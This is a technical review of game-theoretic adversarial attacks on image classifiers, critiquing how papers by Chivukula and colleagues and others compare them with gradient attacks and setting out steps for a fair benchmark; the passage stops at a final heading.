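Chivukula and colleagues tested their VAE-based manipulations on seven MNIST digits, each paired with the digit 8, and on VGGFace2, a collection of face photographs. The face experiments used eight people, and the attacker tried to make the CNN label each of them as Jackie Chan. The scores are errors, defined as 100% minus F1, so a higher score means a more successful attack.

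The FGSM column is for a CNN trained on FGSM's adversarial examples and then tested on the new manipulations. The DeepFool column works the same way, and two more columns are for CNNs trained on the 2019 genetic and annealing manipulations. The means below are calculated from the published errors.

| Classifier trained on | Test images | MNIST | VGGFace2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real images | Unaltered | 2.4% | 14.9% |
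| Real images | Manipulated | 21.6% | 34.5% |
| DCGAN images | Manipulated | 39.1% | 61.8% |
| IWGAN images | Manipulated | 37.2% | 36.0% |
| DeepFool examples | Manipulated | 41.5% | 40.3% |
| FGSM examples | Manipulated | 33.5% | 42.5% |
| 2019 genetic manipulations | Manipulated | 27.2% | 54.5% |
| 2019 annealing manipulations | Manipulated | 27.3% | 52.6% |
| 2021 manipulations (retrained classifier) | Manipulated | 5.3% | 15.2% |

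The MNIST errors of 34% and 42% in the FGSM and DeepFool columns come from the same game-theoretic attack as the 22% error. Neither FGSM nor DeepFool is used as an attack in the table, so these figures don't show that gradient attacks beat the game-theoretic one.

The retrained classifier has by far the lowest mean error on both data sets, but it is also the only one trained on the kind of manipulation used in the test. Carlini and colleagues warn that testing a classifier on the same attack it was trained on probably overestimates its robustness. The FGSM-trained classifier would have had the same advantage if the test had used FGSM.

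The 2021 tables report tests against only one attack, so they don't support the paper's conclusion that the retrained classifier is the most secure against "various types of adversarial attacks". The other attacks appear only in the training data of the other classifiers. Finding out which training works best in general would require testing every classifier against every attack. Even against this one attack, the retrained classifier isn't always the best. For photographs of Jada Pinkett Smith, its error was 20.5%, compared with 18.2% for the classifier trained on the 2019 annealing manipulations.

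Chivukula and colleagues also conclude that their new search finds better manipulations than the 2019 game did, because classifiers trained on the 2019 manipulations make many errors on the new ones. But a classifier trained on one kind of change may do badly on a different kind. The 2021 retrained classifier might do just as badly on the 2019 manipulations, and the paper doesn't report that test.

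### Errors that the attack may not have caused

On six of the seven MNIST pairs, the CNN trained on ordinary digits had a lower error than the one trained on FGSM examples. For 5 and 8, the error was 8.8% with ordinary training and 35.9% with FGSM training. FGSM training may leave a CNN unprepared for VAE-based changes, but that doesn't clearly explain why the error rose so much. The FGSM-trained classifiers may have seen only attacked images and become poor at recognising digits in general. The tables in the 2021 paper give an error on unaltered images only for the CNN trained on real data. The 2019 paper has the same gap, which in the 2021 paper also affects the FGSM and DeepFool columns.

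The effect of GAN training reverses between the papers. Expressed as errors, the 2019 means for one genetic attacker are 42% for the real-data CNN, 27% for DCGAN and 29% for IWGAN. In 2021, the MNIST errors are 22%, 39% and 37%, in the same order. The attacks and CNNs differ, so both results could be correct, but neither paper shows whether GAN images make a classifier more or less vulnerable.

The results for faces are more extreme. The classifier trained on the 2019 genetic manipulations had an error of 100% for Bruce Willis, so it didn't recognise him in any test image. According to the pseudocode, the test set contains both unaltered and manipulated photographs. If so, the classifier also failed on every unaltered photograph of Willis, and the attack can't have caused those failures.

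The experiments may not have used this mixed test set. If half of the positive images are unaltered and the CNN classifies those correctly, its recall is at least 50%. With no false positives, F1 is then at least 0.67, so the error can't exceed 33% even if the attack succeeds on every manipulated image. The CNN trained on real digits had an error of 1.5% on unaltered images of 3 and 8 but 54.7% in the manipulated test, which is inconsistent with an equal mixture and the usual F1.

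Either the test set contained mostly manipulated images, or the program used a different formula. The F1 formula printed in the 2021 paper is in fact unusual because its denominator counts correct answers from both classes, so a perfect classifier would score above 100% whenever the positive class is larger. Readers therefore can't work out from these errors how often the attack succeeded on the manipulated images alone.

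### No perturbation sizes, noise controls or rival attacks

Neither paper reports the size of its final manipulations in any norm. Both plot results against the settings of the search instead. In the 2019 experiments, F1 was lowest, at about 0.5, when the genetic search could change a pixel value by up to about 80 grey levels in one mutation. Larger steps may help the search, or they may just make α bigger. The main tables of the 2021 paper use λ = 50 as an example setting, but its plots stop at λ = 10 for MNIST and λ = 15 for faces, so they don't show how the attack behaves at λ = 50.

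Neither paper has a random-noise control to separate the effect of the search from that of perturbation size alone. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying at least 10,000 random perturbations per image. In a similar test on a two-class problem, CIFAR-10 cats and aeroplanes, *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) compares the size of the smallest successful adversarial perturbation with that of the smallest random one that causes an error, for each image that can be attacked.

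Third, the main tables in both papers omit rival attacks and include only the papers' own. The 2019 paper compares its genetic search with its annealing search, but even that comparison is incomplete without the sizes of the changes, because the stronger attack may have made the larger change.

### What the t-tests test

Both papers support their conclusions with t-tests and very small p-values. In the main tables, each test compares the retrained classifier with one of the other classifiers under attack. For the CNN trained on real digits and one genetic attacker, the p-value is 7.0 × 10⁻⁸. This is strong evidence that the two classifiers' mean scores differ, which was already clear because the retrained classifier did better on all eight pairs. The test doesn't explain why it did better or compare the manipulations with any other attack.

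The tests are unpaired, so they treat the two columns as separate samples. But each row has one score from each classifier for the same two digits, so a paired test would fit the data better. The choice makes little difference when the same classifier scores higher in every row and the gap is large. It matters more for the 2021 MNIST result, where the CNN trained on real digits has a mean error of 21.6% and the retrained one 5.3%. Despite this gap, the p-value is 0.019, because the 54.7% error for 3 and 8 makes the first column very uneven. With seven tests in the table, a standard (Bonferroni) correction would lower the threshold from 0.05 to 0.007, and this result would no longer be significant.

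A more serious problem is that the rows aren't independent. Four of the eight pairs in 2019 include the digit 8. In 2021, every MNIST pair includes it, and every face pair includes Jackie Chan. The 2021 pseudocode also trains a single starting CNN for all pairs, so if that CNN recognises 8s badly, every MNIST row is affected. The p-values reflect how results vary between digits, but not how they would vary if the networks were retrained. The differences between the 2019 experiments on clean images suggest that this variation can be large.

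Both papers also run t-tests across search settings. They change a setting such as the mutation step, record the F1 or error each time, and treat the results as independent samples. For the mutation step, the p-value for the drop in F1 is 8.0 × 10⁻¹⁶. Trying more settings on the same digits can make such a p-value smaller. The tests show that the attack doesn't depend on one lucky setting, but they don't show that it works on more digits or networks.

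Retraining also did less well in the sweeps than in the main tables. When Chivukula and Liu varied the population size, the manipulations lowered F1 from 0.79 to 0.60, and retraining raised it only to 0.75. They describe the effect of population size as periodic, with the strongest attacks at 3,000, 8,000 and 9,000 candidates, but random variation between runs is a simpler explanation.

### The authors' case

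Chivukula and colleagues aimed to build a classifier that withstands an attacker who changes the data repeatedly and sees only the classifier's errors, not to determine which attack is strongest. Such an attacker can't compute gradients, so it can't use FGSM or DeepFool. Given that aim, it makes sense to train classifiers on data generated with FGSM and DeepFool and test whether they resist the new attacker. They don't, and this result is useful because it suggests that training on small pixel-level perturbations may not protect a CNN against changes that a VAE can produce.

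The 2021 paper says that a GAN learns to imitate real images and may not be expected to do well when someone deliberately changes an image to mislead a classifier. The GAN columns show how well ordinary synthetic data work as an alternative to the manipulations.

One defense against the objection about perturbation size is that the payoff subtracts a penalty for every change. But the penalty doesn't guarantee that the final change is small, especially in the 2021 game, where it applies to the latent code instead of the pixels. Reporting the average size of the final change would have answered the objection.

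The lack of gradients doesn't rule out a comparison either. The Boundary Attack needs only labels and predates both papers. Carlini and colleagues were already recommending gradient-free attacks in February 2019, more than two years before the 2021 paper.

The tables support the claim that the manipulations cause many errors in CNNs trained on real images, and that a CNN trained on the manipulations makes far fewer errors on others of the same kind. They don't rank game-theoretic attacks against gradient-based ones, on CNNs or on GANs, because the experiments included no gradient-based attacks.

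*A Variational Adversarial Game Framework for Robust Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) still uses the same kind of test. It applies a game with a variational attacker to classifiers that detect attacks on computer networks. Its abstract reports that adding the manipulated data to the training set makes the classifiers more resilient "against such attacks", so this result, too, is about the kind of attack used in training.

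## Other attacks derived from games, compared with gradient attacks

Other researchers have derived attacks from games, and some compared them directly with gradient attacks. All the attacks in this section also use gradients, so the comparisons show what a game adds to a gradient attack, not whether it can replace one.

### Adversarial training as a game

Adversarial training is the best-known game between a classifier and an attacker. It looks for the weights w that solve

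min over w of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(w; x + δ, y) ]

Adversarial training is a game in which an attacker picks the most harmful perturbation for each image and a defender picks classifier weights that keep the resulting loss low. In practice, the attacker's move is a gradient attack, usually PGD, which the training program runs on each batch of images before updating the weights on the attacked images.

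The quality of the trained classifier depends on the strength of the attack in the inner step. Robey and colleagues trained a CNN on CIFAR-10 with FGSM as the inner attack and an l-infinity limit of 8/255. At the end of training, it classified 94.2% of images correctly under FGSM, but only 1.5% under ten-step PGD and none under APGD. Its accuracy on clean images was 75.4%, lower than under FGSM. Many of the retrained classifiers in the 2019 paper also did better on attacked images than on clean ones. The FGSM example shows that a classifier can do this and still have no resistance to a stronger attack.

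### Adversarial Example Games

Bose, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Example Games*, study an attacker who can't query the target network at all. The attacker knows only what kind of network it is, such as its architecture, and has similar training data. In their game (AEG), a generator g turns an image x, its label y and a random input z into an attacked image. A second network, the critic f, learns to classify the attacked images correctly. The objective is

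max over g, min over f of E[L(f(g(x, y, z)), y)] + λ · E[L(f(x), y)]

where E stands for an average and every attacked image must stay within ε of the original. The second term is the critic's loss on clean images. It keeps the critic accurate on ordinary images, as a real target would be, so λ has a different role here from the one in the 2019 payoff.

An attack on one fixed network can exploit weaknesses that other networks don't share. In AEG, the critic keeps learning to correct the weaknesses the generator exploits, which should push the generator towards weaknesses common to all networks of that kind. For linear classifiers, Bose and colleagues prove that the best generator adds one shared perturbation per class, as the 2019 attacker does, provided the equilibrium classifier gives every pixel value a non-zero weight.

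They also prove that an equilibrium exists if the set of possible classifiers is convex and the generator can produce any perturbation within the limit. Networks with a fixed architecture don't form a convex set, so the proof doesn't cover the networks in their experiments.

The experiments compare AEG with four iterated gradient attacks designed for transfer. One uses momentum, and a second, DI, also applies random transformations to the image at each step. The third adds gradient smoothing so that small shifts of the image affect the attack less, and the fourth favours gradients that pass through a network's shortcut connections. The table gives the mean error on CIFAR-10 over five target architectures, calculated from the published results. DI was the strongest baseline in every case.

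| Network used to compute the attack | DI | AEG | Reported relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 82.9% | 90.5% | 9.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | 68.2% | 92.4% | 36.2% |
| VGG-16 | 62.7% | 92.5% | 44.0% |

The last column averages 29.9%, the gain that Bose and colleagues report for undefended models. (The published error rates give about 47% for VGG-16, not 44%.) In absolute terms, AEG caused about 21 percentage points more error than DI.

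For robust models, the reported gain of 47.2% is the average of 54.1% on five MNIST classifiers and 40.3% on five CIFAR-10 classifiers. These are relative gains, which can look large when errors are rare. On one MNIST classifier trained with PGD, AEG raised the error from the best baseline's 3.1% to 5.9%, a relative gain of 90%. The average gain over the best baseline was 12 percentage points on both data sets.

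All attacks had the same perturbation limit but used different amounts of computation. The baselines ran for 100 steps per image, five to ten times as many as their designers usually used. A trained AEG generator needs only one forward pass per image, but the comparison doesn't count the computation used to train it, which involved up to 20 generator updates per critic update.

The attacks also learned from different networks. The baselines followed the gradients of an ordinary network, while AEG learned from a critic that kept changing, which Bose and colleagues made more robust with adversarial training because this gave the strongest attacks. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) found that one gradient attack on defended CIFAR-10 models added 3.4 percentage points of error when computed on undefended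 networks and 17.2 points when computed on a defended one. Much of AEG's gain on robust models could therefore come from its robust critic. Running DI on the finished critic would test this.

The critic's robustness is less likely to explain the gain on undefended models, because Fenaux and colleagues found that attacks computed on defended networks usually transfer worse to undefended ones. For these models, the generator may instead benefit from having been trained against many versions of the critic. A fair control would compute the gradient attacks on a series of networks too.

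AEG doesn't always outperform gradient attacks. When the attacker knew both the architecture and the training data, DI and the momentum attack caused 99.9% error on CIFAR-10, while AEG caused 98.5%. With a Wide ResNet as the source network, a case that appears only in the appendix, AEG's first version averaged 77.5% and DI averaged 87.9%. A revised version of AEG reached 88.7%.

### BETA and the problem with maximising a loss

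Robey and colleagues object to the zero-sum form of adversarial training, in which both players use the same loss. The cross-entropy loss is, up to a constant factor, an upper bound on the classification error. Lowering this bound limits the classifier's errors, but an attacker can raise it without causing any.

Suppose that a classifier has ten classes and an attacker can choose between two perturbations. The first gives the correct class a probability of 11%, one wrong class 9% and the other eight 10% each. The second gives the correct class 49% and one wrong class 51%. The first produces a higher cross-entropy loss (2.21, compared with 0.71), but only the second makes the classifier answer wrongly. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy would therefore choose the first perturbation and fail.

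Robey and colleagues have the attacker maximise a margin instead, defined as a wrong class's score minus the correct class's score. If the largest margin that any allowed perturbation can reach is positive, an adversarial example exists. If it is negative, none does. The classifier still minimises cross-entropy on the attacked images, so the two payoffs no longer add up to zero. Their attack, BETA (best targeted attack), works as follows:

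1. Start a separate perturbation for each wrong class.
2. Follow the gradient that raises that class's margin, using a standard optimiser such as RMSprop, and bring the perturbation back within the limit after each step.
3. After a set number of steps, return the perturbation with the largest margin.

A classifier whose three scores are −x₂, −x₁ and x₁ illustrates the difference between maximising cross-entropy and using BETA. The image (0, −1) has scores of 1, 0 and 0, so it belongs to the first class, and the perturbation's l2 norm is limited to 0.8. The perturbation that maximises cross-entropy, (0, 0.8), lowers the first score to 0.2 but leaves the others at 0, so the predicted class doesn't change. BETA finds (0.57, 0.57), which gives scores of 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57, so the classifier chooses the third class.

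This problem does not arise with two classes, because cross-entropy then rises whenever the margin does. Chivukula and Liu's CNN has two classes, so BETA would amount to a single gradient attack on the difference between their scores.

Robey and colleagues' guarantee also depends on the attacker finding the largest margin, and a limited number of gradient steps may not find it. They tested BETA with 30 steps on nine of the most robust CIFAR-10 models in RobustBench. Robust accuracy was 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points higher under BETA than under AutoAttack, a difference of at most 17 of the 10,000 test images.

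With nine wrong classes, 30 steps of BETA take 270 forward and 270 backward passes per image, or 540 in total. AutoAttack can need thousands on a robust model, and BETA was on average 5.11 times as fast. But the number of passes BETA needs grows with the number of classes, so the same procedure on ImageNet, with 999 wrong classes, would take about 60,000 per image.

Targeted APGD, also run for 30 steps, is a closer comparison. It tied with BETA on one of the nine models and was slightly stronger on the other eight, by up to 0.13 points. It already attacks one wrong class at a time with a loss based on score differences, so it avoids the problem with cross-entropy. The non-zero-sum game gives a good reason for attacking this way, but it didn't produce a stronger attack.

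Training with BETA as the inner attack may make a classifier more robust than training with PGD. Under 40-step PGD, a network trained with ten-step BETA finished with a robust accuracy of 45.0%, compared with 39.5% for one trained with ten-step PGD. Under APGD, the gap was 1.5 points because the PGD-trained network scored 42.6%. APGD should be at least as strong as PGD, so that network's higher accuracy under APGD suggests that the attack hadn't run long enough or had some other fault. The size of BETA's advantage in training is therefore uncertain.

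### Searching over latent codes

*The Robust Manifold Defense* (Jalal, Ilyas et al., 2019) uses a game to attack classifiers that a generative model protects. Defense-GAN, the best-known defence of this kind, looks for the latent code z whose generated image G(z) is closest to the input, and classifies G(z) instead. This should remove small pixel-level perturbations because the generator can't reproduce them.

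Their "overpowered attack" looks for two latent codes, z and z', that produce similar images but different answers:

max over z, z' of L(C(G(z)), C(G(z'))), with ‖G(z) − G(z')‖ ≤ 2η + ε

Here C is the classifier and L measures how much its two outputs differ. The limit follows from the triangle inequality. If two inputs are at most ε apart and each is within η of its generated image, the generated images can be at most 2η + ε apart. The program turns the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight. One player changes the codes to increase the difference in outputs. The other player is the weight itself, a single number as in PDPGD, which increases whenever the images are farther apart than the limit.

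The attack is "overpowered" because the attacker chooses both images, whereas a normal attacker has to start from a given one. On a classifier that labels faces as male or female, 93% of the pairs met the distance limit, and in 57% of those the classifier gave the two images different labels. The 57% isn't an attack success rate in the usual sense, because the generated faces have no correct label and many had features of both classes, so either label might be reasonable. None of the pairs changed the answer of the complete system, which Jalal and colleagues attribute to the imperfect search for the closest code. This conflicts with their earlier statement that the attack reduces the accuracy of this kind of defence to 0%.

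A related attack on Defense-GAN starts from a real image x and searches for a single code whose generated image is close to x but gets the wrong label. Defense-GAN can reproduce this image almost perfectly, so it doesn't remove the attack. But Defense-GAN may recover a slightly different code, so the attack adds random noise to the generated image and averages the loss over 100 samples.

An earlier gradient attack, which replaced the search for the closest code with a simple approximation when computing gradients, had reduced Defense-GAN's accuracy on MNIST from a claimed 96% to 55%. The latent attack reduced it to 3%, even though Jalal and colleagues set a stricter limit by using the earlier attack's average perturbation size as their maximum. The latent attack clearly did better, but both attacks follow gradients. The latent search and the noise explain the improvement more plausibly than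 the game does, since the only opponent in the game is the penalty weight. The 2021 manipulations also consist of decoded images, so they might have the same advantage against a defence that uses a similar generator.

The perturbations may have been large enough to change how people would read some digits. The published formula divides the l2 norm by the 784 pixels and limits the result to 0.0051, which allows an l2 norm of 4.0, enough to turn 16 black pixels white. The 3% figure would be more convincing with a check that people still read the perturbed images as the original digits.

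Jalal and colleagues also added the overpowered attack to adversarial training. About ten times, they alternated one weight update on 50 pairs of generated images with five passes of PGD training through the data. Under 40-step PGD with an l2 limit of 1.5, the resulting MNIST classifier was 96.3% accurate, compared with 89.9% after PGD training alone. When the limit rose to 2.5, its accuracy fell only to 95.2%, while the PGD-trained classifier's fell to 76.1%.

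Such a small drop could mean that the classifier is very robust, or that PGD no longer finds a useful direction. The Square attack would be a good way to check, since it greatly outperformed PGD on another robust MNIST classifier. It is also surprising that about ten updates on generated pairs would help so much. Repeating the procedure with small random changes to the weights would show whether the pairs mattered.

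A game can also overestimate an attacker by allowing changes that no real attacker would want. *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation* (Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a rephrased spam message kept its meaning and had a similarity of 0.992 to the original, compared with 0.735 for a string of random letters. The random letters were better at evading the filter, so an unrestricted attacker would send them, although they advertise nothing. Benfield and colleagues therefore require a minimum similarity, and report that classifiers trained this way do better on average. The 2019 and 2021 games have no such requirement.

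### What the equilibrium results prove

*Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game* covers networks of fixed width and depth, which the convexity condition in AEG excludes. It proves that a Stackelberg equilibrium exists if the weights and perturbations are bounded and the loss is continuous in both. The result guarantees that a best network exists for the chosen loss, but not that training will find it.

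The paper also states that, if the loss is the margin, the equilibrium network has the highest robust accuracy of all networks with the same structure. The proof is correct that, for any fixed network, the perturbations with the largest margins also cause the most errors. But it then assumes that the network with the best average margin makes the fewest errors, which is not always true.

A linear classifier shows why the claim about robust accuracy needs an extra condition. Suppose that it answers "positive" when wx + b is above 0, and that w and b must lie between −2 and 2. Suppose also that 40% of the inputs are positive, with x = 0.9, and 60% are negative, with x = 0. Setting w = 2 and b = −2 maximizes the average margin because the negative inputs get a large margin, but it misclassifies every positive input. Setting w = 2 and b = −0.9 classifies every input correctly, even if an attacker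 can move x by 0.01.

Even if correct, such a result would compare only networks with the same structure. In the paper's CIFAR-10 experiment, a small CNN trained with the margin loss reached 40.1% robust accuracy, compared with 63% to 71% for the models on which Robey and colleagues tested BETA.

The comparison of different orders of play is more useful for judging the manipulations. For a finite data set and a zero-sum payoff, the attacker does at least as well when the classifier moves first as when both move at once, and does worst when it has to move first itself. In this example, each cell gives the attacker's payoff:

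| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Classifier 1** | 0 | −0.5 |
| **Classifier 2** | −1 | 0 |

If the classifier moves first, the attacker can always get 0. If the attacker moves first, its best choice is attack 2, which yields −0.5. If both move at once and can randomise, the attacker averages −0.33.

The attacker moves first in both game papers, which is the weakest position under their equations, while a standard white-box attack has the advantage of responding to a finished network. An attacker who moves first needs a perturbation that still works after the classifier has adapted, which AEG is also designed to find. The existence proof for this order of play covers neither game, because recall in the 2019 game jumps whenever an image crosses the decision boundary and the 2021 game isn't zero-sum. According to the paper, Chivukula and colleagues also didn't prove that their game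 has an equilibrium.

### Payoff tables from measured attacks

Fenaux and colleagues used a game to compare existing attacks rather than design a new one. They measured how well nine attacks transfer between networks, using 181 models, and put the error rates in a payoff table. The attacker chooses an attack and whether to compute it on a defended or an undefended network. The defender chooses which kind of network to deploy.

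The table shows some CIFAR-10 results with an l-infinity limit of 8/255. LGV trains its source network further at a high learning rate and uses the resulting versions. VNI-FGSM and PGN are iterated attacks that also use gradients at nearby points.

| Attack and source network | Error, undefended targets | Error, defended targets |
|---|---|---|
| LGV, undefended | 98.4% | 15.3% |
| LGV, defended | 91.9% | 18.7% |
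| VNI-FGSM, undefended | 85.6% | 15.7% |
| PGN, defended | 25.5% | 28.3% |
| VNI-FGSM, defended | 29.8% | 29.5% |

LGV is the strongest attack on undefended networks, but a defender who expects it can deploy a defended network and reduce the error to less than 19%. VNI-FGSM computed on a defended network causes an error of at least 29.5% whichever network the defender chooses. No other attack causes a higher error on the network where VNI-FGSM causes 29.5%, so neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. This pair of choices is the equilibrium of the full game with all nine attacks.

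If VNI-FGSM had caused an error rate 0.4 points lower on undefended targets, the defender would have preferred an undefended network against this attack, and the equilibrium would have required both players to randomise. The averages for undefended targets come from only 12 networks, so a different selection could have produced that result.

On ImageNet, the players do randomise between defended and undefended networks. With VNI-FGSM, the error is 58.2% if the attacker's source network and the defender's target network are both undefended, 36.4% if both are defended, 30.0% if only the target is defended, and 34.8% if only the source is. The attacker gains by matching the defender's choice, so the defender tries to avoid a match. At equilibrium, the defender deploys an undefended network 21.5% of the time, and the expected error is 36.1%. A defender who had to announce a single choice would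 pick a defended network, with an error of 36.4%.

Fenaux and colleagues interpret this difference of 0.34 points as a loss caused by transparency. They found such a loss in 11 of 18 combinations of attack and data set, and it never exceeded 1.04 points. But the loss comes from the defender having to commit to one network. In a zero-sum game, a defender could publish the equilibrium probabilities and lose nothing, as long as the attacker didn't know which network would handle a particular image.

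The payoffs also assume that someone attacks every image. Without an attack, the defended CIFAR-10 networks misclassified 12.3% of images, compared with 6.0% for the undefended ones. If each kind of network faces the attack that was strongest against it in the study, the defended network makes fewer errors overall only if more than about 8% of images are attacked. A defender who expects fewer attacks might reasonably leave the network undefended, which would make LGV's strength relevant again.

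In the main table of the 2021 game paper, every test under attack uses the same kind of manipulation, so the table resembles a payoff table with only one row. It can help a defender choose a classifier, but ranking the attacks would require rows for other attacks, including a gradient attack. In a white-box comparison, the attacker would also have to recompute each attack for every classifier.

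## Setting up a fair comparison, step by step

Cinà and colleagues attribute unreliable attack comparisons to mismatched models and metrics, unchecked code and unequal computing budgets. Game-theoretic manipulations are also harder to compare with gradient attacks because they apply the same perturbation to every example in a class, and because the classifier may be retrained between moves. A fair procedure therefore tests all attacks on frozen classifiers first and adds retraining later.

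### State the question

"Is the game-theoretic attack better?" can mean several things, and each needs a different experiment.

| Question | Keep the same | Change | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the evolutionary search a better optimiser? | Payoff, access, frozen classifier | The search | Payoff reached with the same number of passes |
| Is the payoff a better objective? | Search, access, frozen classifier | The objective | Success rate at each perturbation size |
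| Does retraining on the manipulations give a better defence? | Architecture, amount of training, clean images | The attack used for retraining | Errors under newly computed attacks |

The search that solves the game best can find a manipulation that fools fewer images. With λ = 10 and pixel values from 0 to 1, an α of size 0.4 that lowers recall to 0.70 earns a payoff of 3.6, while an α of size 2 that lowers recall to 0.60 earns only 3.0. Researchers should decide whether to compare payoff or recall before they see any results, or they may choose the measure that favours their method.

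### Fix the classifiers and the images

Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) provide a good model for the design in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* They kept the limit on the total change fixed and gradually lowered a cap on the change to any single pixel value. Across three attacks and six undefended networks, caps of 32/255 or less preserved a median of 97% of the original success rate.

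All attacks on a network used the same images, the same l1 limits and 100 steps. The success rate counted only images the network had classified correctly before the attack. Both ImageNet networks were given the same 1,000 photographs, one per class. ResNet-50 classified 766 of them correctly and a transformer 800, and these totals were the denominators for all attacks on each network.

The digit images should be split into a training set, a small tuning set and a test set. A shared perturbation can overfit the images used to find it, so its success rate must be measured on images that weren't used in the search. A per-image attack doesn't have this problem because it works directly on the test images.

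A CNN and a GAN-trained classifier will get different images right. A fair comparison uses the attack success rate on the images that both classified correctly, and includes each one's accuracy on all test images. It also needs several copies of each classifier, trained from different random seeds. Each copy of the GAN-trained classifier needs its own newly trained GAN, because GANs also vary between runs.

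### Match access, goal and sharing

Fenaux and Kerschbaum rank attackers' knowledge by what an attacker can derive from it. Someone with the model's weights can compute its scores, and someone with the scores can read off the labels. By the same reasoning, someone with the labels for a set of images whose correct answers are known can compute the model's recall on them. The 2019 attacker therefore knows less about the model than an ordinary label-only attacker.

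Fenaux and Kerschbaum treat training data as a separate kind of knowledge, so an attacker who has the weights but no training images cannot be ranked above or below the 2019 attacker, who has the images but not the weights. If every attack gets the same labelled training images, the remaining differences in access are easy to rank.

All attacks should pursue the same goal, such as making 7s pass as 9s, and treat the 9s in the same way. Attacks that apply one perturbation to every image should be compared separately from attacks that compute a new one for each image. The annealing search may change only certain pixels near the strokes, so the other attacks should have the same restriction. Running the gradient attack again without the restriction would show how much the restriction weakens it.

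### Choose one measure of size

The 2019 payoff penalises l2 size, so the l2 norm of the change, x' − x, is the natural measure. But the payoff sets no upper limit on that size. To plot success against size, one can set a limit ε and scale α down to norm ε whenever its norm is larger. Clipping pixel values afterwards cannot make the change larger. One can drop the size penalty in these runs because the limit already controls the size of the change.

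An attack must respect the perturbation limit throughout its search. Shirian and colleagues tested attacks that ignored the limit while searching and had their finished perturbations clipped to fit it. On a CIFAR-10 network with a limit of 16/255, APGD succeeded on 46.7% of images with clipping at the end and on 92.2% when it optimised within the limit. For FMN, the rates were 3.8% and 91.9%. Shrinking a finished α to fit the limit could understate the game-theoretic attack's strength just as badly.

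The original payoff, with its penalty and no limit, is best run separately. The size of the resulting α then sets the size for the other attacks. Shirian and colleagues matched sizes in a similar way. They measured the l1 size of each successful capped perturbation, then reran the uncapped attack on the same image with that size as its limit.

The comparison was of perturbation shapes, so it used only images on which the capped attack had succeeded. On CIFAR-10, the rerun APGD succeeded on 99.3% of these images. The capped version's rate on them is 100% by construction, so the difference doesn't show that the rerun is weaker. A test of strength has to include the images on which either attack failed.

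### Count the passes

With the default annealing settings, the temperature falls from 1,000 to about 6 in 11 levels of 50 candidates each. A full search makes 550 evaluations, not counting three outside the main loop. Each evaluation runs the whole training set through the CNN, so every training image goes through 550 forward passes and no backward passes.

The search therefore uses 550 passes per image, just over a quarter of the 2,000 that *AttackBench* allows. A gradient attack with one forward and one backward pass per step could take 275 steps with the same number of passes.

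The total number of passes for one attack depends on the number of training images. With 6,000 training 7s, one search takes 3.3 million passes. Evaluating the 9s too, as the pseudocode does, roughly doubles this, although recall can be computed without them. Five annealing attackers would use 2,750 passes per training 7, or 16.5 million in total.

The attacker can reuse α, so the table shows the computation needed to find it divided by the number of images the attacker later changes. The assumed genetic search has 3,000 candidates and 20 generations.

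| Later images | Annealing, passes per image | Genetic search, passes per image | Per-image attack at its full limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33,000 | 3,600,000 | 2,000 |
| 1,000 | 3,300 | 360,000 | 2,000 |
| 10,000 | 330 | 36,000 | 2,000 |
| 100,000 | 33 | 3,600 | 2,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.3 | 360 | 2,000 |

The annealing search requires less total computation after 1,650 later images, and the genetic search after 180,000. A shared gradient perturbation has the same advantage, so a fair comparison gives each shared attack the same total number of passes over the same training images. Per-image attacks can keep their limit of 2,000, with the total reported beside it.

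The genetic search also retrains the CNN after each generation. If each retraining took 25 epochs (passes through the training data), as the 2021 MNIST classifier's original training did, 20 generations would add 500 forward and 500 backward passes per training image. This computation is part of the defense and should be listed separately.

In the 2021 game, one round of searching over both latent vectors takes up to 10,100 evaluations, because each vector has 50 entries and each entry needs up to 100 trials and one final check. Each evaluation requires the decoder to produce new images.

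The comparison should report running time alongside the number of passes. In AttackBench's l-infinity tests on CIFAR-10, the original APGD code averaged fewer passes per image than AdvLib's PGD (1,530 versus 1,990) but took 2.5 times as long.

### Tune every attack equally

AttackBench ran nearly every attack with its default settings. The main exception was C&W, whose usual 10,000 steps would have exceeded the limit on passes. Using defaults applies the same rule to every attack, but it can favour an attack whose designers chose its defaults on similar images. Researchers comparing only a few attacks can instead try the same number of settings for each, choose each attack's best setting on the tuning images, and keep it fixed during testing.

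Shirian and colleagues' results show how tuning only one side of a comparison could mislead. Without a cap, APGD succeeded on 95.6% of CIFAR-10 images with one start and 98.1% with five. With a cap of 16/255, the rates were 91.8% and 93.9%, so the cap lowered the success rate by about four points in both cases. Comparing the capped attack with five starts to the uncapped attack with one would have made the drop appear to be less than two points.

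Some settings also change the evaluation budget. Chivukula and Liu varied the annealing reduction rate from 0.5 to 0.9 (the default is 0.6). At 50 candidates per temperature, a rate of 0.5 gives 8 temperatures and 400 evaluations, while 0.9 gives 51 temperatures and 2,550 evaluations. They found rates between 0.5 and 0.6 best, so the shortest searches seemed to work at least as well as searches several times as long. Either the extra candidates added little or the differences were noise. Testing the rate alone would require keeping the total at about 550 evaluations, which means trying only 11 candidates per temperature at a rate of 0.9.

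### Report curves, costs and failures

The results for each attack should include robust accuracy at every size limit, the number of passes used for the search and for tuning, and the running time. An output should count as a success only if the classifier gets it wrong and the change is within the limit. If the program crashes or runs out of passes on an image, that image should stay in the total as a failure. The results should also include the checks for faulty gradient attacks, especially the success rate without a size limit.

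An attack with several random starts counts as successful on an image if any start fools the classifier. In one test, Shirian and colleagues instead kept only the candidate with the highest cross-entropy loss. This can discard a success because a perturbation with a higher loss may still leave the classification correct, as Robey and colleagues showed.

Curves of attack success against perturbation cap shouldn't be smoothed. When Shirian and colleagues attacked the ImageNet transformer with APGD, the attack succeeded on 63.5% of images without a cap and on 78.8% with a cap of 32/255. Any perturbation allowed under the cap is also allowed without it, so the uncapped search must have missed perturbations that work, which a smoothed curve would have hidden.

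### Use paired tests on the same images

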